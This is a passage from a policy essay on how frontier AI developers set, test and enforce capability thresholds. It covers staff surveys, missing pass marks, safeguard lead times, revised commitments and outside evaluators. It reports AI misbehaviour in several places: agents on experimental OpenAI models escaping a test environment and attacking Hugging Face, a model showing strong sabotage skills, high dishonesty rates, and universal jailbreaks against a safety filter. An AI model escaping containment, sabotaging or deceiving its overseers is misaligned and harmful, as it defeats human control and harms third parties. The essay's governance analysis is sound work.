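For Opus 4.6, the question was whether the model had a better-than-even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to agent software and tools. Five people's answers implied that it could already do the job or soon would. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

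Anthropic had a good reason to contact some of them, because several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their view, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. But it contacted only the people whose answers suggested that the threshold had been crossed. If two of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. It would be fairer to have someone outside the company question everyone again, or a random sample.

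METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly said the model was below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that fifteen people, not sixteen, had ended up putting the chance below 50%. It dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had read only summaries of the exchanges.

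The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who saw a 1% chance and people who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box. The result would still have been 0 of 16 if all sixteen people had put the chance at 40%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people towards low answers. The survey opened by telling them that it was one of the main inputs to the decision on whether to rule the threshold in or out. It also labelled the table containing the main question as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". At a company whose leaders are known to doubt the capability, staff would probably know which answer was expected even without such wording.

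Even so, Anthropic could have reported the original answers, including all five dissents, and still ruled the threshold out under its earlier rule. Five of sixteen is 31%, well under half, and the median productivity boost was twofold, below the limit of threefold. But because Anthropic had set no rule beforehand for Opus 4.6, readers had to trust its judgment that the answers were reassuring enough.

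Some outsiders were much harsher than METR. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but described Anthropic as "marking their own homework" and saw a clear potential for groupthink and social pressure. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had made the right decision about the model, but through a process that was "breaking down".

Anthropic conceded much of this in advance. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", said it was in a "gray zone", and expected that near-future models could well cross the threshold. It also wrote the report on sabotage risks that its policy would have required if the threshold had been crossed, and the other main requirement, ASL-3 security, was already in place. Deciding that the threshold had not been crossed therefore spared Anthropic relatively little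 extra work, which makes it less likely that avoiding this work was the reason for the decision.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this judgment on its own evaluations, not the survey, and on the model having been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic didn't use the veto and made no redactions.

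People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Respondents to a May 2026 survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people's impressions did not match their measured productivity. METR suspected that the highest estimates were too high. Overestimating AI's effect would make a staff survey more likely to raise a false alarm, so it can't explain Anthropic's zero. But it means skeptics could dismiss an alarming survey as easily as worried critics can dismiss a reassuring one.

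Anthropic later revised the threshold, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). In its September card for Opus 5.5, it reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. A measured speed-up is better evidence than a poll of opinion, but the burden of proof still matters. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that METR estimated in early November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. He argued that Anthropic should have declared the threshold reached for Mythos 5.2.

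If Anthropic has to declare only when its best estimate is at least a doubling, 1.9 falls just short. If it has to declare unless it can rule out a doubling, it must declare, because the range extends to 3. The two organisations may not have been measuring quite the same thing, since Anthropic counts only acceleration that is sustained and due to AI. METR (2026) separately judged that Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. That assessment was earlier and based on less internal information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text.

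### Results without a pass mark

The February 2026 survey and the dispute over Mythos 5.2 would have been easier to judge if Anthropic had announced beforehand which results would count as crossing the threshold. Its rivals have the same problem. In June 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the reports usually did not explain why the models' often strong results indicated safety.

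OpenAI's o3 did well on one biology test and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed it below High, without saying what scores would have led it to rate the model High. Its deep research system solved 70% of a set of professional hacking challenges, and OpenAI concluded that its models were not succeeding "sufficiently". Google DeepMind published results on six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described the results on one group of simulated networks only as "generally higher" than those of Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three.

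Companies can also change how they read a test after seeing the scores. Anthropic wrote of Sonnet 3.7 that one set of biology questions had become too easy to rule anything out. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models didn't mention this and noted only that the models scored below the threshold on the same questions. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The recalculation was an improvement, but it shows how much freedom a company has in choosing the number it compares with its threshold.

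Other reviews found gaps in what companies disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and called for more openness where reporting was limited. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. METR's notes on Anthropic's veto and editing rights are the kind of disclosure *Audit Cards* recommends.

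The complaint about missing pass marks was still fair in November 2026. To judge whether Mythos 5.2 could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic had teams work on harmless research problems for 16 hours. In two exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was bad at judging novelty.

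Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have put it over. Mythos 5.2 would have crossed the threshold if Anthropic had promised to declare CB-2 when a model saved more than ten working days, but would have fallen well short if Anthropic had promised to wait for a plan that scored 5 out of 10 for feasibility. A leader who chooses between these measures after seeing the results can pick the one that keeps the model below the threshold.

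The companies have reasons for not publishing precise thresholds. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and preferred the flexibility to argue each case. Anthropic kept a list of the weapons-related capabilities that concerned it, but shared it only with selected organisations. For security reasons, Meta withheld details of how its threat scenarios would work.

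Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the steps of an attack but not the pass mark, because an attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that a company will act when a plan scores 5 out of 10.

The argument for flexibility is stronger, but flexibility would also let a sceptical company explain away a real warning. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the limits Anthropic had set for automated research, yet METR agreed that the model could not automate that research. A company that followed those limits rigidly would have declared the threshold crossed when almost nobody believed it had been. A doubting leader could fairly use this case to argue against all fixed limits, but the false alarm would have required little more of Anthropic than the report it wrote anyway.

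A workable compromise is for the company to set two scores for each test before running it. Below the lower score, the company may rule the capability out, and above the higher one it must declare the threshold reached. Between the two, it applies the cheaper safeguards while it looks for better evidence. If a test becomes too easy for a model, the company may replace it for later models but has to act on the result it already has. If Anthropic had used 0.6 as the lower score for its research tasks, Opus 4.6's score of 0.612 would have fallen between the two. Anthropic could then have used its survey of sixteen employees to help design the next test, without relying on it to clear the model.

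## Acting once a threshold is crossed

After declaring that a model has reached a threshold, a developer still needs working safeguards to protect people. A company that never expected to need them will have to build them while it holds back a finished model and its rivals keep selling theirs.

### How long safeguards take

OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks in February 2026, and has given one of the fuller public accounts of the safeguards it applied. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes them as the product of an "intensive, months-long" effort. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model then rates how dangerous each one is. Customers who often make high-risk requests have to prove their identity.

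OpenAI had two advantages that a doubting developer would lack. It modelled the filter on the one it had built for biology the previous July, and it expected the crossing. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card predicted in November 2025 that models would cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future", which happened within three months.

Even so, testers who spent 3,526 hours attacking the filter found six complete universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six forbidden requests in a set. They also found 132 dangerous exchanges that the filter should have blocked. The UK's AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it could still detect and ban people who got past the filter. A company that waits until it needs a filter to build its first one should expect more failures than this.

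Monitoring a company's own use of its models can take longer. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months, but still considered the monitoring inadequate as a safeguard because it reviewed activity only afterwards. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. Ten months after the monitoring began, it still did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

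The next crossing was faster and more disruptive. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to this finding and the July attack. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and stopped many other jobs until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, and the company released it that month.

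Four weeks is therefore possible for one of the richest developers, whose large security teams had been strengthening its systems since July. A small company would be much slower. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter of METR passed on a warning from the startup world that a 30-person company might have to stop all other work and move everyone onto security. Painter had also seen commitments push companies to hire security and safety staff early, once leaders realised this work could one day delay their next model.

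The timeline below compares two small companies that host their own models. The durations are assumptions, loosely based on these accounts.

| Task | Company that starts on the day of the crossing | Company that prepared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiting engineers | Months 0–3 | Already done |
| Building filters and monitoring | Months 3–6 | Month 0–1, adapting an existing filter |
| Attacking and repairing the filters | Months 6–8 | Months 1–3 |
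| Protecting the weights | Months 3–12 | Months 0–4, finishing work already begun |
| Earliest release | Month 12 | Month 4 |

The delay is the lead time minus the notice. If an alert threshold gives six months' notice and the unprepared company acts on it, the delay falls from twelve months to six. If its leaders dismiss the alert as a fluke, the delay remains twelve months.

A twelve-month delay could ruin the product, because open models are only months behind on cyber tasks and free rivals might overtake the model before the company could sell it. The weights would also stay on poorly protected servers for most of the year, and a filter doesn't prevent theft. The company could, within days, move the only copies to machines with no network connection, but its own staff could then hardly use the model. Its leaders would be under great pressure to decide that the threshold was wrong.

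### Why open weights leave no second chance

A company that hosts its model can correct a mistake after release. OpenAI relied on this when it judged the remaining risk from GPT-5.3-Codex acceptable. It expected to catch people who broke through the filter, to pay outsiders for reporting new jailbreaks, and to repair the filter quickly. None of this works on a downloaded copy, because the company has no account to ban and no filter it can repair.

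People also keep finding better prompts, tools and training methods for models that are already public. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any half-year that someone finds a technique that lifts a particular model over a threshold. Over three years, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A company that hosts the model can add safeguards when that happens, but a company that publishes the weights has to allow for the full three years of risk when it publishes them.

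The trigger for open weights therefore has to take effect before publication, with a wider margin than the trigger for a hosted model. A sceptic can fairly argue that newer open models will probably make the published model irrelevant within three years, but only if other developers publish models that are at least as dangerous.

One precaution is to host the exact final version for a few months first, and publish the weights only if nobody has shown in that time that the model has the dangerous ability. Mistral partly did this with its 23-day preview of Large 4. The delay may cost little for a company that earns money from hosting, but customers who need to run the model on their own machines would have to wait.

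### Why companies rewrite promises that fall due

A commitment costs almost nothing on the day a company makes it. Suppose a twelve-month delay would cost an unprepared company €5 million a month, or €60 million in total. A leader who sees a 2% chance that the trigger will fire will treat the expected cost as €1.2 million. If the trigger does fire, the company will pay fifty times what the leader had in mind when signing. The leader will also be inclined to conclude that the rule is faulty, since it requires delaying a model that seems obviously harmless.

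Investors add to the pressure. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the people who pay for enormous training runs will not accept commitments that reduce their returns. Gallagher quotes them in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. That article presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog that has accused several developers of breaking their commitments, so it gives one side's case.

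Anthropic has made two of the most disputed changes. According to METR's index, it issued version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, the same month it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The new version narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with access to the systems that handle the model weights. There is a good case for this change, because stopping a determined employee is much harder than stopping outside criminals, and a standard that can't be met helps nobody. But Anthropic made the change just before it needed to meet the standard, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it had found a flaw in the standard or lowered it to one it could meet.

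Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the central promise to pause development if the required safeguards were not ready. According to Gallagher, one reason was the incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached. Karnofsky described this as "an enormous amount of pressure", but did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

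Critics tend to give Karnofsky's reason too little credit, because dropping the promise may make Anthropic's declarations more honest. In the five-link model, Anthropic weakened the fifth link to strengthen the fourth. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much the company still does after it declares that a threshold has been reached.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, as reported in *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Before doing so, it would confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the danger.

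The idea had appeared earlier in METR's original proposal, which Painter said had an escape clause for a developer who believes that AI risk is already intolerably high and that stopping would make things worse. Such a developer could continue, but would have to notify the authorities, press for government intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was real and present. Leaders who doubt the danger would find this clause very awkward to use, because they would have to announce something they don't believe. That makes it a better clause for their company than OpenAI's, which requires much less.

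### Learning from evidence, or moving the line

Defenders of these revisions argue that the early thresholds were guesses and that a company should correct a guess when it learns more. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Gallagher cites, similarly argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to fix the best standards in legislation. The defenders' best example is Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's threshold became binding and the company slowed development. OpenAI then said it would extend its framework to require stronger evidence that models behave as intended, so a threshold that had slowed its work led to stricter rules.

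Critics also cite xAI and Google. One week after xAI set a limit of 50% on the dishonesty rate in the MASK honesty test, it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Google had promised new evaluations for any material increase in performance. In February 2026 it updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later said it had run extra ones.

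A company that changes a commitment has learned something if it would have made the same change for a model that scored lower, and has given way if it would not. Nobody can observe that, but the date of the change is a useful clue. OpenAI wrote its clause about rivals before it needed it, so people could at least criticize it in advance. Anthropic's security change and xAI's exemption each came when a particular model was about to require it, so they are harder to accept on trust.

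### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to the first serious public argument about whether a developer had broken a framework that the law now required it to follow. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation five days after the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards once a model reached High cyber capability, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Misalignment safeguards protect against the model itself, for example if it deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project did not dispute that OpenAI had safeguards against criminals.

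OpenAI replied that its framework required the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so did not need them. In the system card, it admitted that the existing wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal use of a model with High cyber capability required the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning.

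The critics have the better case on the wording. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) seems to interpret the text as the critics do, and it was posted ten months before there was a model to dispute. OpenAI noticed the ambiguity only "recently", although it had been predicting since November that a model would cross the threshold.

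OpenAI's view of the risk was more reasonable, because a model that can hack but can't stay on task for long is unlikely to escape and stay hidden. Apollo Research, which tested the model for OpenAI, found low rates of covert deception. But it also found strong sabotage skills, and warned that the results might weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours on difficult hacking tasks. This makes it harder to assume that the model lacks long-range autonomy, though it doesn't prove that the model has it.

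OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High for cyberattacks because it could not rule that capability out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of the ability. It admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists as a research category, meaning an area where the company was still developing threat models and tests. On OpenAI's reading, the misalignment safeguards therefore depended on a condition that nobody could reliably show had been met. A drafter should check for this fault in any trigger with two conditions.

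No official finding on GPT-5.3-Codex appears to be public. In February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, but no court has yet ruled on this. The July attack shows that the monitoring OpenAI was still developing in February mattered within months, though not that the February release was unsafe, since different models carried out the attack.

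The Midas Project made a separate allegation in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra contained none of the risk tiers that its Frontier Governance Framework requires, including the one for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it was complying and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. A company with two frameworks can argue about which one applies, so a drafter should write a single framework.

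### What a doubter can agree to now

Preparing safeguards in advance is worth more to a sceptical leader than it may seem, because it saves time whenever the test sets off the trigger, including on false alarms. In the timeline, preparation saved eight months, worth €40 million at €5 million a month. With the invented test used earlier, 116 models in every 1,000 would set off the trigger, even if only 20 were dangerous. Preparation is therefore worth about 11.6% of €40 million, or €4.6 million per model, before counting any harm it prevents. A leader who counts only the 2% of models they think are dangerous might value it at €800,000. Leaders who distrust the test because they expect more false alarms have more reason to prepare.

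A small company can start with a filter for ordinary abuse, such as spam or simple malware, and keep a written plan for extending it. It can also list the people it would move onto security and work out how to take the weights offline. A rehearsal takes a day or two. Staff pretend that the next model has crossed each threshold and write down exactly which safeguards the framework would then require. OpenAI could have found its ambiguous sentence this way in November and fixed it before a finished model depended on its meaning.

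The framework should also make rules harder to weaken quickly than to strengthen. For example, a company could promise to publish any weaker rule and the reasons for it 90 days before it takes effect, and to apply it only to models whose training starts after that. Opus 4 would then have had to meet the earlier security standard. If a sentence in the framework has two plausible readings, the stricter one should apply until the next model. Under that rule, GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed the misalignment safeguards.

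These rules would sometimes delay a harmless model because of an obvious mistake. The company could keep an escape clause for such cases, provided that using it is uncomfortable. METR's version, which requires the company to warn the authorities and the public, suits a claim that rivals have already made the world dangerous. If the company claims instead that the threshold was wrong, then before releasing the model it could publish the test result, the old rule and its reasons for setting that rule aside.

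Finally, the framework should name a person who can stop a release without the chief executive's agreement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has its Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, but leaves the decision with the company's leaders. OpenAI's newer rule for its own research goes further. When monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A similar rule for releases could allow more time, with the company postponing a release if the named person has not confirmed in writing within, say, ten days that every required safeguard is working.

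A sceptical chief executive can easily accept this power, because it has no effect on the company if nobody ever needs it. But the chief executive will probably choose who holds it, and may choose someone who shares those doubts or is afraid of losing their job. The framework can make that harder by requiring the company to tell its board and staff within a week whenever it overrules, replaces or dismisses this person.

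## Having outsiders set, test or enforce the trigger

A chief executive who expects no dangerous capabilities can give the power to stop a release to someone who agrees. An outsider whom the company can neither choose nor dismiss is harder to influence, but may know much less about the model. Companies in banking and aviation have assessed their own risks under public supervision, and researchers and investigators have studied the results.

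### Banks that estimated their own risks

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a lower estimate let them hold less capital. Supervisors had to approve each model first.

Approvals were slow, and large banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. A company could therefore have a loan from one bank whose estimate of its default risk set the capital requirement, and another from a bank whose estimate did not yet count. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares such banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default within a year. Estimates that set the requirement were 22 to 29% lower, which cut the required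 capital for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5%.

Borrowers then defaulted more often than the banks had estimated. Using the actual default rates would have raised the required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The underestimation was worst at banks that were short of capital, and under the version of the rules that gave banks the most discretion.

The banks probably knew about the risk, because they charged these borrowers interest rates at least as high as the others paid. But Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks had lowered their estimates for existing borrowers when the rules changed. The bias was greatest in new loans. An estimate can therefore be too low without anyone deliberately altering it. This is a more likely danger than deliberate alteration at an AI company whose leaders are honest but expect no dangerous capabilities.

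*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found a similar pattern in loans that several banks make jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially on loans that were large, risky or hard to judge from outside. An earlier version of the study, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, reported differences of up to one percentage point in the chance of default across a bank's portfolio.

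Supervisors had approved all of the German banks' models, so outside approval did not prevent the bias. The interest rates the banks charged were a better guide to the risk, because a bank lost money if it set its rates too low. An assessor can similarly compare an AI company's sales material with its safety report. Mistral advertises Large 4 as one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity. If it told a regulator that the model had little cyber capability, the regulator would have good reason to ask which statement was true.

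### An aircraft maker that helped certify its own plane

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf.

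In its final report on the crashes, published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that this arrangement created conflicts of interest and that the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. In a Boeing simulator, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and described the condition as catastrophic, but Boeing withheld this result from the FAA. On several occasions, employees authorised to act for the FAA failed to pass on important safety information. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

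Boeing expected pilots to cope, much as an AI developer that doubts its model is dangerous expects the model to fail a dangerous task. Boeing's own employees had the evidence against that expectation. An outsider who checks an AI company therefore needs the raw test results, and the company's staff need a way to contact that outsider without a manager's permission.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

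Behn and colleagues could prove the banks wrong because some borrowers default every year. The median loan in their study had an estimated 0.38% chance of default, so a bank with 10,000 such loans would expect 38 defaults a year. If the true chance were a third higher, the bank would see about 51, and a supervisor would probably notice the difference within a few years.

AI developers have no comparable record of losses. Suppose a company releases five models a year, and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The company would have a 36% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. If the risk were 4% per model, that chance would be 13%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be little evidence of which figure was right, and a developer's estimate could stay wrong for much longer than a bank's.

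Aviation regulators grounded every 737 MAX after the second crash, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Outside checkers do have one advantage with AI, because they can run the same model on the same test thousands of times. A bank supervisor can't repeat a loan to see how often the borrower defaults.

### Four jobs for an outsider

The table uses the earlier example of a doubting developer whose five links each hold 70% of the time, so the whole chain holds 17% of the time. It assumes an outsider raises the links in question to 95%.

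| Outsider's job | Links it strengthens | What the developer still controls | Chance that the whole chain holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set the threshold | Threshold covers the capability | When and how hard to test | 23% |
| Schedule and run the test | Testing starts in time and draws the capability out | Which model the tester gets | 31% |
| Review the results and declare the threshold reached | Someone accepts the result | What evidence the reviewer sees | 23% |
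| Enforce the promise | Safeguards go into force | Whether the trigger ever fires | 23% |
| All four | All five | Very little | 77% |

If outsiders only set, only test or only enforce the trigger, the chance that the developer keeps its commitment stays below one in three. A developer whose leaders expect no dangerous capabilities can therefore give outsiders real control over one of these jobs and remain almost as unreliable as before.

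#### Setting the threshold

If a public body sets the capability level, the developer's leaders cannot leave out a danger they find implausible. Governments also know things about attackers that companies do not. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large developers, accepts that outside assessment can be particularly useful in classified areas where a company may lack the data or expertise.

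Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has complained that a few large American companies are writing the rules. A common threshold would also address that complaint, provided that smaller developers have a say in it. But officials may set the threshold at the wrong level and take years to correct it, so developers should be able to challenge it with published evidence. So far, lawmakers have mostly set limits on computing power and left the capability levels to the companies.

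#### Running the test

An outside tester helps most when the developer would otherwise have stopped testing after the first low score. The British and American government institutes already do some of this testing, including that of GPT-5.3-Codex and Kimi K3 described earlier. Neither appears to have the power to block a release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. For the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. Such access helps with the second link, because the tester doesn't have to wait for a model's release.

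A tester may also want to keep the questions from the developer, which could otherwise train the model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that the company has taken part in a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this to be most useful for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. A government could then ask the model about real weapons without revealing its concerns to the company.

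Once an open model is public, outsiders can test it without such an arrangement, and a developer who doubts the danger cannot stop them. METR tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 without the company's involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. However, any warning from such tests comes too late to prevent the model's release.

#### Reviewing the developer's report

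METR's reviews of Anthropic show that a careful reader can add a lot without repeating every test. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's low estimate of the risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6, but would probably have disagreed if the evidence in the company's report had been all it had to go on. Anthropic had reached the right answer without showing enough support for it. A leader who expects no dangerous capabilities will also be right when the model happens to be harmless, and reviewing the reasoning offers the best chance of finding out whether the same method would fail on the next model.

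The second review exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level of its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

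Anthropic still made the decision. METR published its review on 5 November, but the review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and Anthropic had released newer ones by then. A reviewer who can only comment afterwards may improve the next report but cannot make a developer accept the current one. To repair the fourth link, the reviewer needs to finish before the release and have the authority to declare that the threshold has been reached.

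### Outsiders with desks inside the company

Closer access could shorten that delay. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. The six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

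A developer can still withhold much of the evidence from an outside assessor's published report. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is a real danger if the subject is how to automate AI research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers could not check much of the reasoning. A committed sceptic would therefore have little reason to change their mind.

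Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the arrangement with bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank supervisor's authority comes from law. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks people with such ties would probably have to withdraw from a financial audit.

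The criticism that METR lacks authority is stronger than the criticism that it lacks independence. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on whether the threshold might have been crossed, which a reviewer beholden to the company would have avoided. But METR would have no legal right to stay involved if Anthropic's next chief executive considered outside review a waste of time.

OpenAI's version is narrower. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering four organisations:

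- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards, and has a preliminary agreement to test its monitoring.
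- Goodfire analyses what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these assignments includes deciding whether a model has reached a biological or cyber threshold. They may reveal a model that works against its developers, but they do little to ensure that a dangerous capability leads to the safeguards OpenAI's framework would require.

The terms also limit what the outsiders can learn and publish. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee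 who is not on an approved list. They also cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

These rules would be a poor defence against a case like Boeing's, where employees already knew the crucial facts. Apollo does have one useful protection, which is that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

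### Has a doubting developer accepted the same?

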